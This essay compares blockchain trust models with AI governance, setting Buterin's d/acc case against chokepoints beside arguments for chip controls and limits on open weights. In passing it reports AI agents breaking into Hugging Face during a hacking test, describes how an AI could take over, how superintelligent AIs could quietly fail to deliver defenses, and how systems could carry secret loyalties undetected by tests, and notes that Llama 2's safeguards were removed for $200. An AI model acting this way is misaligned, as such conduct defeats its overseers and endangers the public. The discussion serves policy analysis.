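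A joint promise ought to be easier to keep than one a company makes alone, because each company has less reason to fear that its restraint will only help the others. Yet the accord has no legal penalty for signatories that break it, and it does not cover developers who did not sign. An external auditor could make a breach easier to notice, but somebody would still have to act on the finding. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An official can pressure the companies, but the appointment did not make the accord legally binding.

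### How many people have to behave

Even when a protocol replaces a promise, users must still rely on some people. In his 2020 essay "Trust Models", Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people". By that definition, no blockchain application is fully trustless, so he compares degrees of trust by asking how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, what motive they need, and how badly the system fails if they behave otherwise. Each trust model is named for the answers to the first two questions.

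- In a 1 of 1 system, a single party must behave. Karim Khan's email account was of this kind. So is access to money in a payment channel, such as those of Bitcoin's Lightning Network, where two people lock up funds and settle between themselves. Either can freeze the other's money for a time.
- In an N of N system, everyone must behave and nobody can stand in for a member who fails. Buterin calls this the "dystopian" case. Web certificates come close to it, because a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so one bad authority can put any site at risk. Ali's talk mentions a company in Turkey that issued wrong certificates for Google.
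- In a majority of N system, more than half must behave. Bitcoin and Ethereum work this way, though Ethereum needs two thirds to make blocks final. The model is worth more when N is large and no few participants dominate.
- In a 1 of N system, one honest participant is enough. On Arbitrum, the layer 2 network, an operator posts results to Ethereum, and anyone who reruns the transactions and finds an error has several days to prove it.
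- In a 0 of N system, users depend on nobody else. Someone who runs a node and checks each block personally is in this position.

Buterin considers 1 of N much closer to 0 of N than to 1 of 1. A user may deal with only one party at a time in both 1 of N and 1 of 1 systems, but in a 1 of N system the user can find another if that party disappears or turns hostile. He also warns against perfecting one part of a system while neglecting the rest. Even people who check every block themselves rely on a few others to notice bugs in the checking software, so removing the last bit of trust elsewhere can add little security.

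Complexity makes that reliance worse. In a post from his vitalik.eth account, Buterin describes a hypothetical protocol with hundreds of thousands of nodes that keeps working even if 49% of them are malicious. He argues that the protocol is not trustless if it also has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and five kinds of PhD-level cryptography, because users have to believe the "high priests" who tell them what it does.

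A single system can have different trust models for different failures. Szabo describes mix networks, invented by the cryptographer David Chaum, which pass a message through a chain of relays to hide who is writing to whom. One honest relay is enough to keep the sender private (1 of N), but every relay must work for the message to arrive (N of N). The designers accepted the risk of lost messages because a sender can resend a message but cannot take back a leaked identity.

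One trust assumption can also depend on another. On Arbitrum, one honest checker can expose a false result, but only if Ethereum includes the proof before the deadline. A hostile majority of Ethereum's validators could exclude the proof until the deadline passed, and the false result would stand. Buterin therefore classifies the safety of such networks as depending on a majority of the underlying blockchain's participants. He rates networks that attach a zero-knowledge proof to every batch of transactions as safer, because the blockchain never accepts an unproven result.

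The question about motive matters most for the 1 of N model. Checking other people's results takes work and by default earns nothing, so Arbitrum's safety depends partly on checkers being slightly altruistic, unless its designers reward them. Even a network with thousands of potential checkers can go unchecked if everyone assumes that someone else is checking. Majority systems also assume that participants are not secretly coordinating, since ten thousand validators that belong to one company are effectively a single participant.

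### Working the numbers

Suppose a system has ten participants, each honest with probability 0.9, and that one participant's honesty has no bearing on another's. All ten are honest with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. For a lower threshold, the calculation adds up the chances of every sufficient number of honest members. If k members must be honest, the system works with probability

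P(k) = the sum, for i from k to 10, of C(10, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(10 − i),

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of ten.

If there is also a 5% chance of a single event that corrupts everyone at once, the system works with probability 0.95 × P(k), because it always fails when the event occurs. P(k) cannot exceed 1, so no threshold can raise that probability above 95%.

| The system works if | Independent participants | With a 5% chance of a common failure |
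|---|---|---|
| its only participant is honest | 0.900 | 0.855 |
| all ten are honest | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| at least seven are honest | 0.987 | 0.938 |
| at least six are honest | 0.998 | 0.948 |
| at least one is honest | 0.9999999999 | 0.950 |

With independent participants, an N of N system is far worse than relying on one person, and a majority system is far better. Lowering the requirement from six honest members to one reduces the risk of failure from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 10 billion. With the common event, the same change reduces the risk only from 5.2% to 5.0%. Adding participants wouldn't help either, since the event would corrupt them too. Designers in this position should guard against the event itself, which could be a bug in software that all the participants run, a court order that reaches all of them, or a bribe large enough to tempt them all. Ethereum's separate client programs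 are a defense against a shared bug, but not against a court order or a bribe.

The threshold also trades off safety against liveness. Suppose ten people hold keys to a shared fund, and each has a 10% chance of being a crook who would help to steal the money or block a payment. If any one key opens the fund, there is a 65% chance that at least one holder can steal it. If all ten are required, a theft needs ten crooks and almost never happens, but a legitimate payment goes through only 35% of the time. Requiring six keys reduces the chance of a theft to about 0.015% and the chance of a blocked payment to about 0.16%. Proposals to make AI chips depend on several parties' signatures face the same tradeoff.

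The White House accord looks weak on this measure. If its purpose is to prevent a serious failure at any of the six companies, all six have to keep their word. If each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six would is about 53%. That figure is only an illustration, and the companies are not independent, since one company's broken promise could pressure the others to break theirs.

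### The cost of doing without law

These calculations take the honesty of each participant as given. In an open network, anyone can join anonymously and buy as much computing power or stake as they can afford, so an attacker may be able to buy a majority. In *Trust at Scale*, the University of Chicago economist Eric Budish (2024) concludes that making such a purchase unprofitable has a high and ongoing cost.

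His argument is easiest to follow for Bitcoin. Miners compete for the block reward until their costs use it up, so a network that pays R dollars per block gets about R dollars' worth of honest computing. Outvoting the honest miners for t blocks therefore costs an attacker at least about t × R. If a successful attack would earn V dollars, the network is secure only if t × R is greater than V. The reward for every block therefore has to exceed V / t, whether or not anyone ever attacks, and this minimum doubles if the value at stake doubles.

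Budish reports that Bitcoin's miners have received about $250,000 per block in recent years, or $36 million a day. Assuming for illustration that an attack takes one day, those payments would deter only attackers who stood to gain less than about $36 million. To deter an attack worth $36 billion, Bitcoin would have to pay miners a thousand times as much, or about $13 trillion a year. In some of Budish's scenarios, the cost of deterrence exceeds the output of the world economy. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, an attack has no net cost, because the attacker collects the block rewards in place of the honest miners.

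Law is cheaper than Bitcoin's security because it deters crimes without being present at each one. A bank robber has to overcome the guards and then the police who come to help them, and still faces prison. The same police and courts can protect thousands of banks, as long as robbers don't attack them all at once. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of guards, and it needs as many for a coffee purchase as for a billion-dollar transfer. Reputation also lasts longer than the latest payment for it. A brand is more trustworthy than its past day's advertising budget would suggest, because a firm that cheats its customers loses a reputation it took years to build.

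Budish himself gives the main reply to his argument. If an attack destroys the attacker's equipment or deposit, whether or not it succeeds, the attacker loses all of that capital instead of a day's running costs. He estimates that this makes an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, which could explain why nobody has yet brought down Bitcoin or Ethereum with such an attack. For Bitcoin, the loss would come from a collapse in the currency's price, which would make specialized mining machines worthless. But the collapse would also hurt every honest owner, and a saboteur might welcome it.

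Ethereum can punish attackers more precisely by destroying their deposits. In a 2016 blog post that Budish quotes, Buterin rejected Bitcoin's approach, in which the network deters attackers by "constantly" spending as much as they would, partly because it "kills trees". If Ethereum's validators earn 3% a year on their deposits, the network pays out about 0.008% of the total stake each day. Reversing a final block would cost the attackers at least a third of the total stake, some 4,000 times the daily payment, which falls within Budish's range. In a companion paper, Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden show that such targeted confiscation is impossible for a broad class of protocols that includes Bitcoin's, but possible under restrictive conditions for a class that includes Ethereum's.

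Even then, confiscation works only if proof of the offense spreads before the attackers can withdraw their money. The offense must also leave proof, and a majority that only leaves out certain people's payments leaves none, because it signs nothing contradictory. People must then respond through the social layer, where they first have to agree on who is at fault. Budish's objection is therefore much weaker for thefts that rewrite Ethereum's history than for censorship.

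His comparison also assumes a legal system that can find the attacker and wants to protect the victim. That assumption is reasonable for most bank customers in stable countries, and law is the better choice for them. It fails for someone whose own government, or a more powerful foreign one, is the threat. Budish explicitly limits his conclusion to blockchains in their "pure form", without implicit support from the law. Actual blockchains get some of that support, since police can arrest an attacker they can identify and courts can order an exchange to freeze stolen coins. This makes large attacks riskier, but the same courts can also give orders to exchanges, builders and validators in their jurisdiction.

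## The defensive accelerationist case against chokepoints in AI

Governments can also give such orders to AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer, according to Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026). Access returned after a few weeks. In *AI #175*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this but objected that the government had set a precedent for taking down a model at 90 minutes' notice, over what he considered a misunderstanding.

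Customers around the world lost a tool because one company ran it and one government could command that company. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would have kept working, including for criminals, who could use it to find and exploit flaws in software. Supporters of d/acc acknowledge this danger but would rather make computers and people harder to attack than put a few trusted parties in charge of the technology.

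### From distrust to defense

Buterin's two essays on d/acc, *My techno-optimism* and *d/acc*, contain an argument with five steps.

1. Safety that depends on good people being in charge fails when those people change their minds, lose their positions or give in to pressure. Blockchain designers start from the same premise.
2. Whoever is at the center can cause the disaster. Blockchain designers already treat operators as possible thieves or censors, and Buterin adds institutions that make mistakes. He notes that governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.
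3. When attacking is easier than defending, people look for a protector, who may then stay in power for good. This premise is new. Buterin expects such a world to go through a war of all against all and end in rule by the strongest.
4. Some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and people can choose to develop those first. This premise is also new.
5. If everyone can use these defenses, people need a protector less and have less reason to accept a chokepoint.

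The argument depends mostly on its new premises. Ether exists only as an entry in a ledger, so a signature check can stop a forged payment no matter how many people attempt one. No protocol constrains a virus, so whether defenders can beat it depends on biology and engineering, and the answer may be different for each threat.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus, any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open-source instructions, and filters clean the air indoors. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home when they are infected, and the disease dies out. As a rough estimate, if these people infect nobody and the other 40% behave as before, the outbreak shrinks only if each case would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 people. Voluntary precautions are enough if the filters keep that number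 at 2, but not if a more contagious virus keeps it at 4. A government that can force people to stay home then starts to look attractive again.

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. The matching defenses are secure software, biological protection, and tools that help people judge information. The LessWrong post *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects to a later version of this reply, which Buterin wrote about a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills most or all people. It argues that such an AI would probably find a better method than any that people had prepared for. In that scenario, AIs would also be developing the defenses, and the best AIs would all be allies, so they could fail to deliver a defense that mattered. This is a serious problem for d/acc, because even if millions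 of people own an air tester, they share a single point of failure if one company's AI designed it and nobody else can check the design.

Buterin also explains why he won't drop any part of the program. Spreading powerful technology without strengthening defense would leave people exposed until a protector took over. Strengthening defense through central control could lead to something like philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined "freedom tag", a device everyone wears that streams video and audio for machines to interpret. Trying to hold technology back would delay large benefits and favor whoever cheated.

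In 2023, Buterin ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather see one party monopolize a technology too dangerous for everyone to have or see it delayed for ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. People who answer Buterin's polls don't represent the public, but the result suggests that his audience feared concentrated power more than slow progress.

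### What carries over from Ethereum

| Ideal | In Ethereum | In Buterin's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Open and verifiable tools | Anyone can read the code and check each block | Open-source vaccine instructions, and software with a mathematical proof that it does what it should |
| No indispensable operator | If one node drops a payment, another can pass it on | A personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own device |
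| Rules on an equal footing | The validity check ignores who is paying | Limits on AI hardware that bind every country |
| Penalties instead of permission | Anyone with the deposit may validate, and offenders lose it | Anyone may build or use AI, and those responsible for harm can be sued |

Equal footing is the hardest of these to carry over to AI. Buterin criticizes export controls on AI chips for assuming that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He also rejects a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. If limits are necessary, Buterin wants them to apply to everyone, as in his plan for a temporary worldwide cut in AI computing power. But unlike Ethereum's validity check, which software applies automatically, a hardware limit needs international bodies to administer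 it, and those bodies would themselves be a chokepoint.

### Liability in place of licensing

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They accepted that fifty years would be long enough to build good defenses. But if AI matches people within three years and far surpasses them three years later, they argued, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin therefore considers which regulation he could support.

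He is wary of detailed rules because they age quickly. SB-1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, would have required safety measures from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose training had cost only $6 million, by Buterin's account. Liability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a technical threshold. It also needs no licensing office to decide in advance who may build AI. Buterin considers four groups who might have to pay for harm:

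- Users decide what an AI does, so he thinks liability fits them best. It would encourage companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that respond to their user's intentions, rather than AI that acts on its own. The drawback is that a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay.
- Deployers, the firms that offer AI as a service, usually have money and can influence how safe the service is. An open-weight model may have no deployer, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed.
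- Developers are also able to take precautions. He suggests a kind of tax on control: people may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use part of it for the public's purposes.
- Owners or operators of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe would have to pay for having left it insecure. Buterin considers this option underexplored and the friendliest to d/acc, because it would reward people everywhere for securing their computers and laboratories.

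Suppose an anonymous user tells an open-weight model to extort money, and the model breaks into a laboratory and uses the equipment there to make a dangerous virus. The victims cannot find the user, there is no deployer, and the developer gave the model away. But the victims can find the laboratory, and it has assets. If the laboratory had expected to pay for the harm caused by such a break-in, it would have had a reason to prevent one.

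That reason weakens as the possible harm grows. If the laboratory is worth $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm in this way, the expected harm is $10 million a year. But the laboratory cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50,000 a year. It has little reason to spend $1 million on security that would save the public $10 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers could then refuse to cover a laboratory and so decide whether it may operate, which is close to licensing.

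Buterin concedes that liability does not cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and which governments usually exempt from their own safety rules. He calls both liability and the hardware limit stopgaps. He estimates that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so either measure only provides time to build defenses.

### The Foundation's mandate and the Mohist manuals

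The Ethereum Foundation applies similar ideas to its own work in the mandate it published in March 2026. The mandate requires Ethereum to have four properties, abbreviated as CROPS. Censorship resistance means nobody can selectively exclude valid use. Open source and free means the code has no hidden or privileged parts and anyone may copy and change it. Privacy means a system exposes no more of its users' data than necessary. Security means things do what they are claimed to do, "no more and no less".

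The mandate is about Ethereum, but the Foundation writes that the same principles could have led to projects in AI, and one of its examples involves an AI assistant. A wallet might come with an assistant that flags risky payments using a proprietary model nobody can inspect, while secretly reporting on the user. The Foundation would instead offer several independent filters that users can check and override. This is d/acc on a small scale, since users get protection without having to obey whoever provides it. It works less well for people who cannot tell a good filter from a bad one, who are often the people thieves target.

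The "walkaway test" is harder for AI to pass than for Ethereum. A business that relied on Fable 5 failed it in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch the model off. An open-weight model on the business's own computers would have kept working, but the test also requires that a system keep evolving. If the developer disappeared, users could adapt the model they had, but few could afford to train a better one. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski puts the full cost of a new version of a leading model in the billions of dollars.

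The Foundation's approach to defense draws on the Mohists, a philosophical school in ancient China. They wrote and distributed manuals that taught cities to resist ladders, tunnels and floods, because they believed stronger defense everywhere would reduce suffering. They also joined wars on the side they judged to be under attack. The Foundation wants only to write the manuals and stay out of individual conflicts. This keeps it neutral in one respect, because every city gets the same manual and the Foundation doesn't have to decide who the aggressor is, but the manuals do little for a city that has no masons to build the walls.

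The comparison fits some technologies better than others. An air filter, like a city wall, cannot be used to attack anyone. An AI model that finds software flaws can help its user repair or exploit them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organized an open letter against the June order, told Hendrix that Mythos will write working attack code on request. Fable comes from the same base, but Anthropic retrained it to refuse such requests and put a filter in front of it. If everyone had a model like Mythos, the result would depend on whether defenders repaired their software before attackers exploited it. The case for open access is therefore much stronger for specific defensive tools than for general AI models.

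Buterin, too, sometimes accepts a chokepoint when the danger is great enough. The mandate rules out kill switches in Ethereum, but his hardware plan amounts to one for industrial AI chips. The difference is reasonable if runaway AI could do far more damage than a payment that nobody can stop.

### Buterin's positions in 2026

In a February 2026 X post, Buterin objected to treating AI as a race for speed. He wanted people to choose a "positive direction" over "undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). His suggestions included running models locally, using them privately, and letting AI agents pay each other and settle disputes through Ethereum.

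In March, Buterin distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. He had become one of its largest donors almost by accident. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of its supply, and he gave part of it to the institute, which sold it for about $500 million. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, the institute then moved toward cultural and political campaigns, arguing that it had to counter the AI companies' lobbying. Buterin feared that large, well-funded campaigns would produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", such as a government ban on open-source AI or government backing for a single approved company. He pointed instead to about $40 million he had recently committed to research on secure hardware and systems.

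He still supported slowing AI down. On 8 November, after voters in ten US states had decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, he defended the movement against building new data centers. Frances (2026) summarizes his reasons in *Crypto Bubble Check*. Better algorithms will let today's data centers do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, so the delay is short. The world needs that time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. Science would be delayed less than AI, because many other things also hold it back. Supporting local votes fits his dislike of central authority better than a national campaign would. However, a ban on new data centers favors companies that have already built theirs.

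His fullest statement came three weeks later, in a dispute with Scott Alexander, a blogger he has admired since his teens. They disagreed about what people should do if they believe their own AI company is building something that could destroy the world. One answer is to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), which for an employee means quitting and warning the public. Alexander opposes making this the main strategy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely, and he worries that SURA would ruin the fallback, which he calls Plan C.

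In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Plan C, in which AI companies that take safety seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, and then put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Buterin's moral objection draws on Alexander's own earlier idea that honest debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Like violence, a technological lead helps whoever holds it, whether or not they deserve it. Buterin argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he thinks Plan C differs only in tone from openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. Plan C also breaks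 his first rule for neutral mechanisms, because its outcome is good only if specific people come out ahead.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (1 December 2026) reports Buterin's practical objections to Plan C. He argues that the plan assumes its followers can make a superintelligent AI safe, work on its safety separately from its abilities, and stay in control under pressure. If several companies adopted the plan, each might treat the others' progress as a threat, and the careful companies would race one another. Companies protecting a lead would also have reason to keep secrets and trust fewer people.

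These are good reasons to distrust Plan C, but they don't solve Alexander's problem that if the careful companies stop, the less careful ones may reach superintelligence first. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for a similar reason. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his views.

He also proposes a "transparent sandbox", in which different jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, the trained parameters it needs to run, so that no single organization could easily obtain them all. If three jurisdictions each held an essential part and had an independent 10% chance of acting in bad faith, there would be a 0.1% chance that all three would conspire to misuse the model, but a 27% chance that at least one could block its use. That risk of blocking may be acceptable for a very dangerous model, but not for one that hospitals need every day. Countries outside the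 arrangement would still depend on those inside it.

EconoTimes also reports that Buterin is sympathetic to open-weight developers, whose models give countries an alternative to relying on a few firms. The two ideas suit different models, since nobody can split up weights that are already public. Critics stress that nobody can recall them either. Alexander is neutral on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, which would leave some time to prepare for any danger they pose.

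### Support from outside d/acc

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The incident supports the claim that the center can be a source of danger. antirez, the creator of the database Redis, cites it in arguing that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a leading company, while it tests a new model or when someone with access makes a mistake. The incident proves that a closed laboratory can lose control of its agents, but it isn't proof that open models are safer, since their dangers would come later and from many more users.

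*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines deliberate abuse by people at the center. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to obey, or at least to stand aside. Advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties that security tests don't detect. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy. In terms of trust models, a country that was safe as long as enough people refused an illegal order would instead have to trust a handful of people.

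Davidson and his colleagues examine what future AI could make possible, so their analysis cannot show how likely a coup is. It supports Buterin's fear of concentrated power more than it supports his remedies. They want AI companies to share access to their strongest systems with several parties, which fits d/acc. But they also recommend audits for secret loyalties and closer government oversight of AI companies, and both depend on institutions with the authority to inspect and correct a developer.

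Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closer to Buterin's remedies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which contrasts nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation is meant to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licensing or restrictions on open weights. Resilience means strengthening society's defenses wherever an attack might land, for example with a good email filter, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce as the cost of building capable models falls. They also argue that it makes everyone depend on the few companies allowed to have such models, so if one of those companies fails, there may be little else to stop the harm.

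Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rely on crypto's values, so it provides independent support for the case against chokepoints. However, they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. On that timescale, hospitals, banks and software companies could strengthen their defenses as new threats appeared. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, much of that work would come too late, which is why Buterin combines resilience with measures to slow AI down.

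## The case for control points and accountable authorities in AI governance

Supporters of stronger AI governance start from harms that nobody can reverse or compensate. If someone uses a laboratory's equipment to release a deadly virus, a court can later make the laboratory pay, but that doesn't undo the deaths. These supporters conclude that someone must be able to stop a developer or a user beforehand. That power requires control points, which supporters of d/acc call chokepoints.

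### When one bad user is enough

A mechanism that treats every user alike also serves malicious users. A payment network can tolerate this because one thief's payments leave most other users unharmed. But a tool that helped anyone build a biological weapon would be safe only if everyone with access behaved, which in Buterin's terms would make it an N of N system.

Suppose each user has a one in a million chance per year of committing a mass killing with the tool. If 1,000 vetted scientists have it, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 0.1%. If a million people have it, the chance is 63%. Anyone who expected risks like these would tolerate a lot of unfairness from a licensing office. But the numbers are invented, and they leave out the defenses that d/acc's supporters hope will stop attacks.

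The best-known version of this worry is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass, but students would still work out the secret, and pieces of glass would lie around for decades. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

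He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every crime. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

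Bostrom argues that the world would need real-time surveillance everywhere to be safe from any black ball of the "easy nukes" kind (a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction), in some cases before the dangerous invention exists. Narrower measures would protect against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine.

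Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This is weak support for watching everyone, but better support for the narrower measures, which restrict freedom much less and could be worthwhile even if a black ball is unlikely. He also accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford protection against it, which is the goal of d/acc. But there may be no such protection against some technologies, and he thinks nuclear weapons could be one of them.

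### Why regulate chips

Uranium gave governments something to count. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the computing power of the specialized chips that train and run large models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for regulating AI through this hardware. They point to four properties:

- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a large building.
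- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or model almost for free.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Few firms make it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

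Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why regulators could not control the worst risks from AI by punishing harmful uses of finished models, as they do with most products. First, running one copy of a model takes so little hardware that regulators could not find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. Second, a single use can do widespread harm. A pathogen design, for example, can spread across the internet once a model has produced it. Training a leading model, unlike running one, needs a large data center, so regulators have a chance to intervene before any copies exist.

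Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing, and that finding out could expose private or commercial data. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability every year, so controlling hardware delays the spread of that ability but doesn't prevent it. Some dangerous models may never need much hardware. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing that GPT-4 did. The researchers therefore want controls only on industrial-scale computing, and only where waiting until harm occurs would be unacceptable.

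### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, companies such as Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the legal performance limits, and Washington tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing requirement worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centers, and a data center in Singapore needed no US license to buy them.

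A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers anywhere now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a license, with an exception for some US-related firms. The same rule formally removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, so US controls now focus on hardware.

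Enforcement has been slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June, but the government put it on its trade blacklist only in late November 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings. Prosecutors have acted in another case, charging three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of US technology to China.

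The government has also licensed direct sales, allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one step behind its newest, on condition that Nvidia give up 25% of the revenue. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it authorized nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to figures from a House of Representatives committee reported in the Romanian article. Far fewer had arrived by summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

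This record is better evidence that chips are a workable control point than that Washington has used them well. Investigators could follow shipments and sales records, which they could not have done with copied software. But tracking chips is of little use if the government waits two years to act on what it finds, or approves the sales itself.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

Keeping AI from terrorists is somewhat easier for a government than holding back China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims its nonproliferation proposals at terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with a license for each sale, inspections and chips that can report their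 location. They expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did when they secured Soviet nuclear material after 1991.

Their second concern is the public release of model weights. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers, and the government was able to shut down Fable 5 in June because only Anthropic ran it. Nobody can do either once the weights are public. Hendrycks and colleagues call such weights "irreversibly proliferated" and consider their release potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build biological weapons. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Scientists with a legitimate need could still use such a model after an identity check.

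Safety training gives little protection once a model's weights are released. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one chip and $200. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Hendrycks and colleagues judge technologies by nearly the same test as Buterin. They want technologies that favor defenders to be available to everyone, and those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe to be restricted. They disagree with many supporters of open weights about which group AI belongs in. In biology, they argue, a new pathogen can spread long before anyone has a cure. Power grids and water systems often run software that goes unpatched for years or decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. They grant that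 frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are easier to defend. Whether a given AI model favors attackers may therefore depend on whether the target is a power station or a browser.

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. Scott Alexander estimated this lag at about six months. If he is right, a hospital that began replacing vulnerable equipment on the day a closed model could first attack it, and took three years to finish, would still be exposed to attacks from open models for about two and a half years.

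This is a small-scale version of the short-timelines objection that Buterin found so compelling: superintelligence may be only about six years away, too soon for d/acc's defenses to be ready. Slowing the dangerous work means overruling people who want to continue. The two camps disagree less here than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe nonproliferation as temporary, a way to gain time to repair infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Buterin concedes in *d/acc* that holding a technology back can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, and doubts only that it can work forever.

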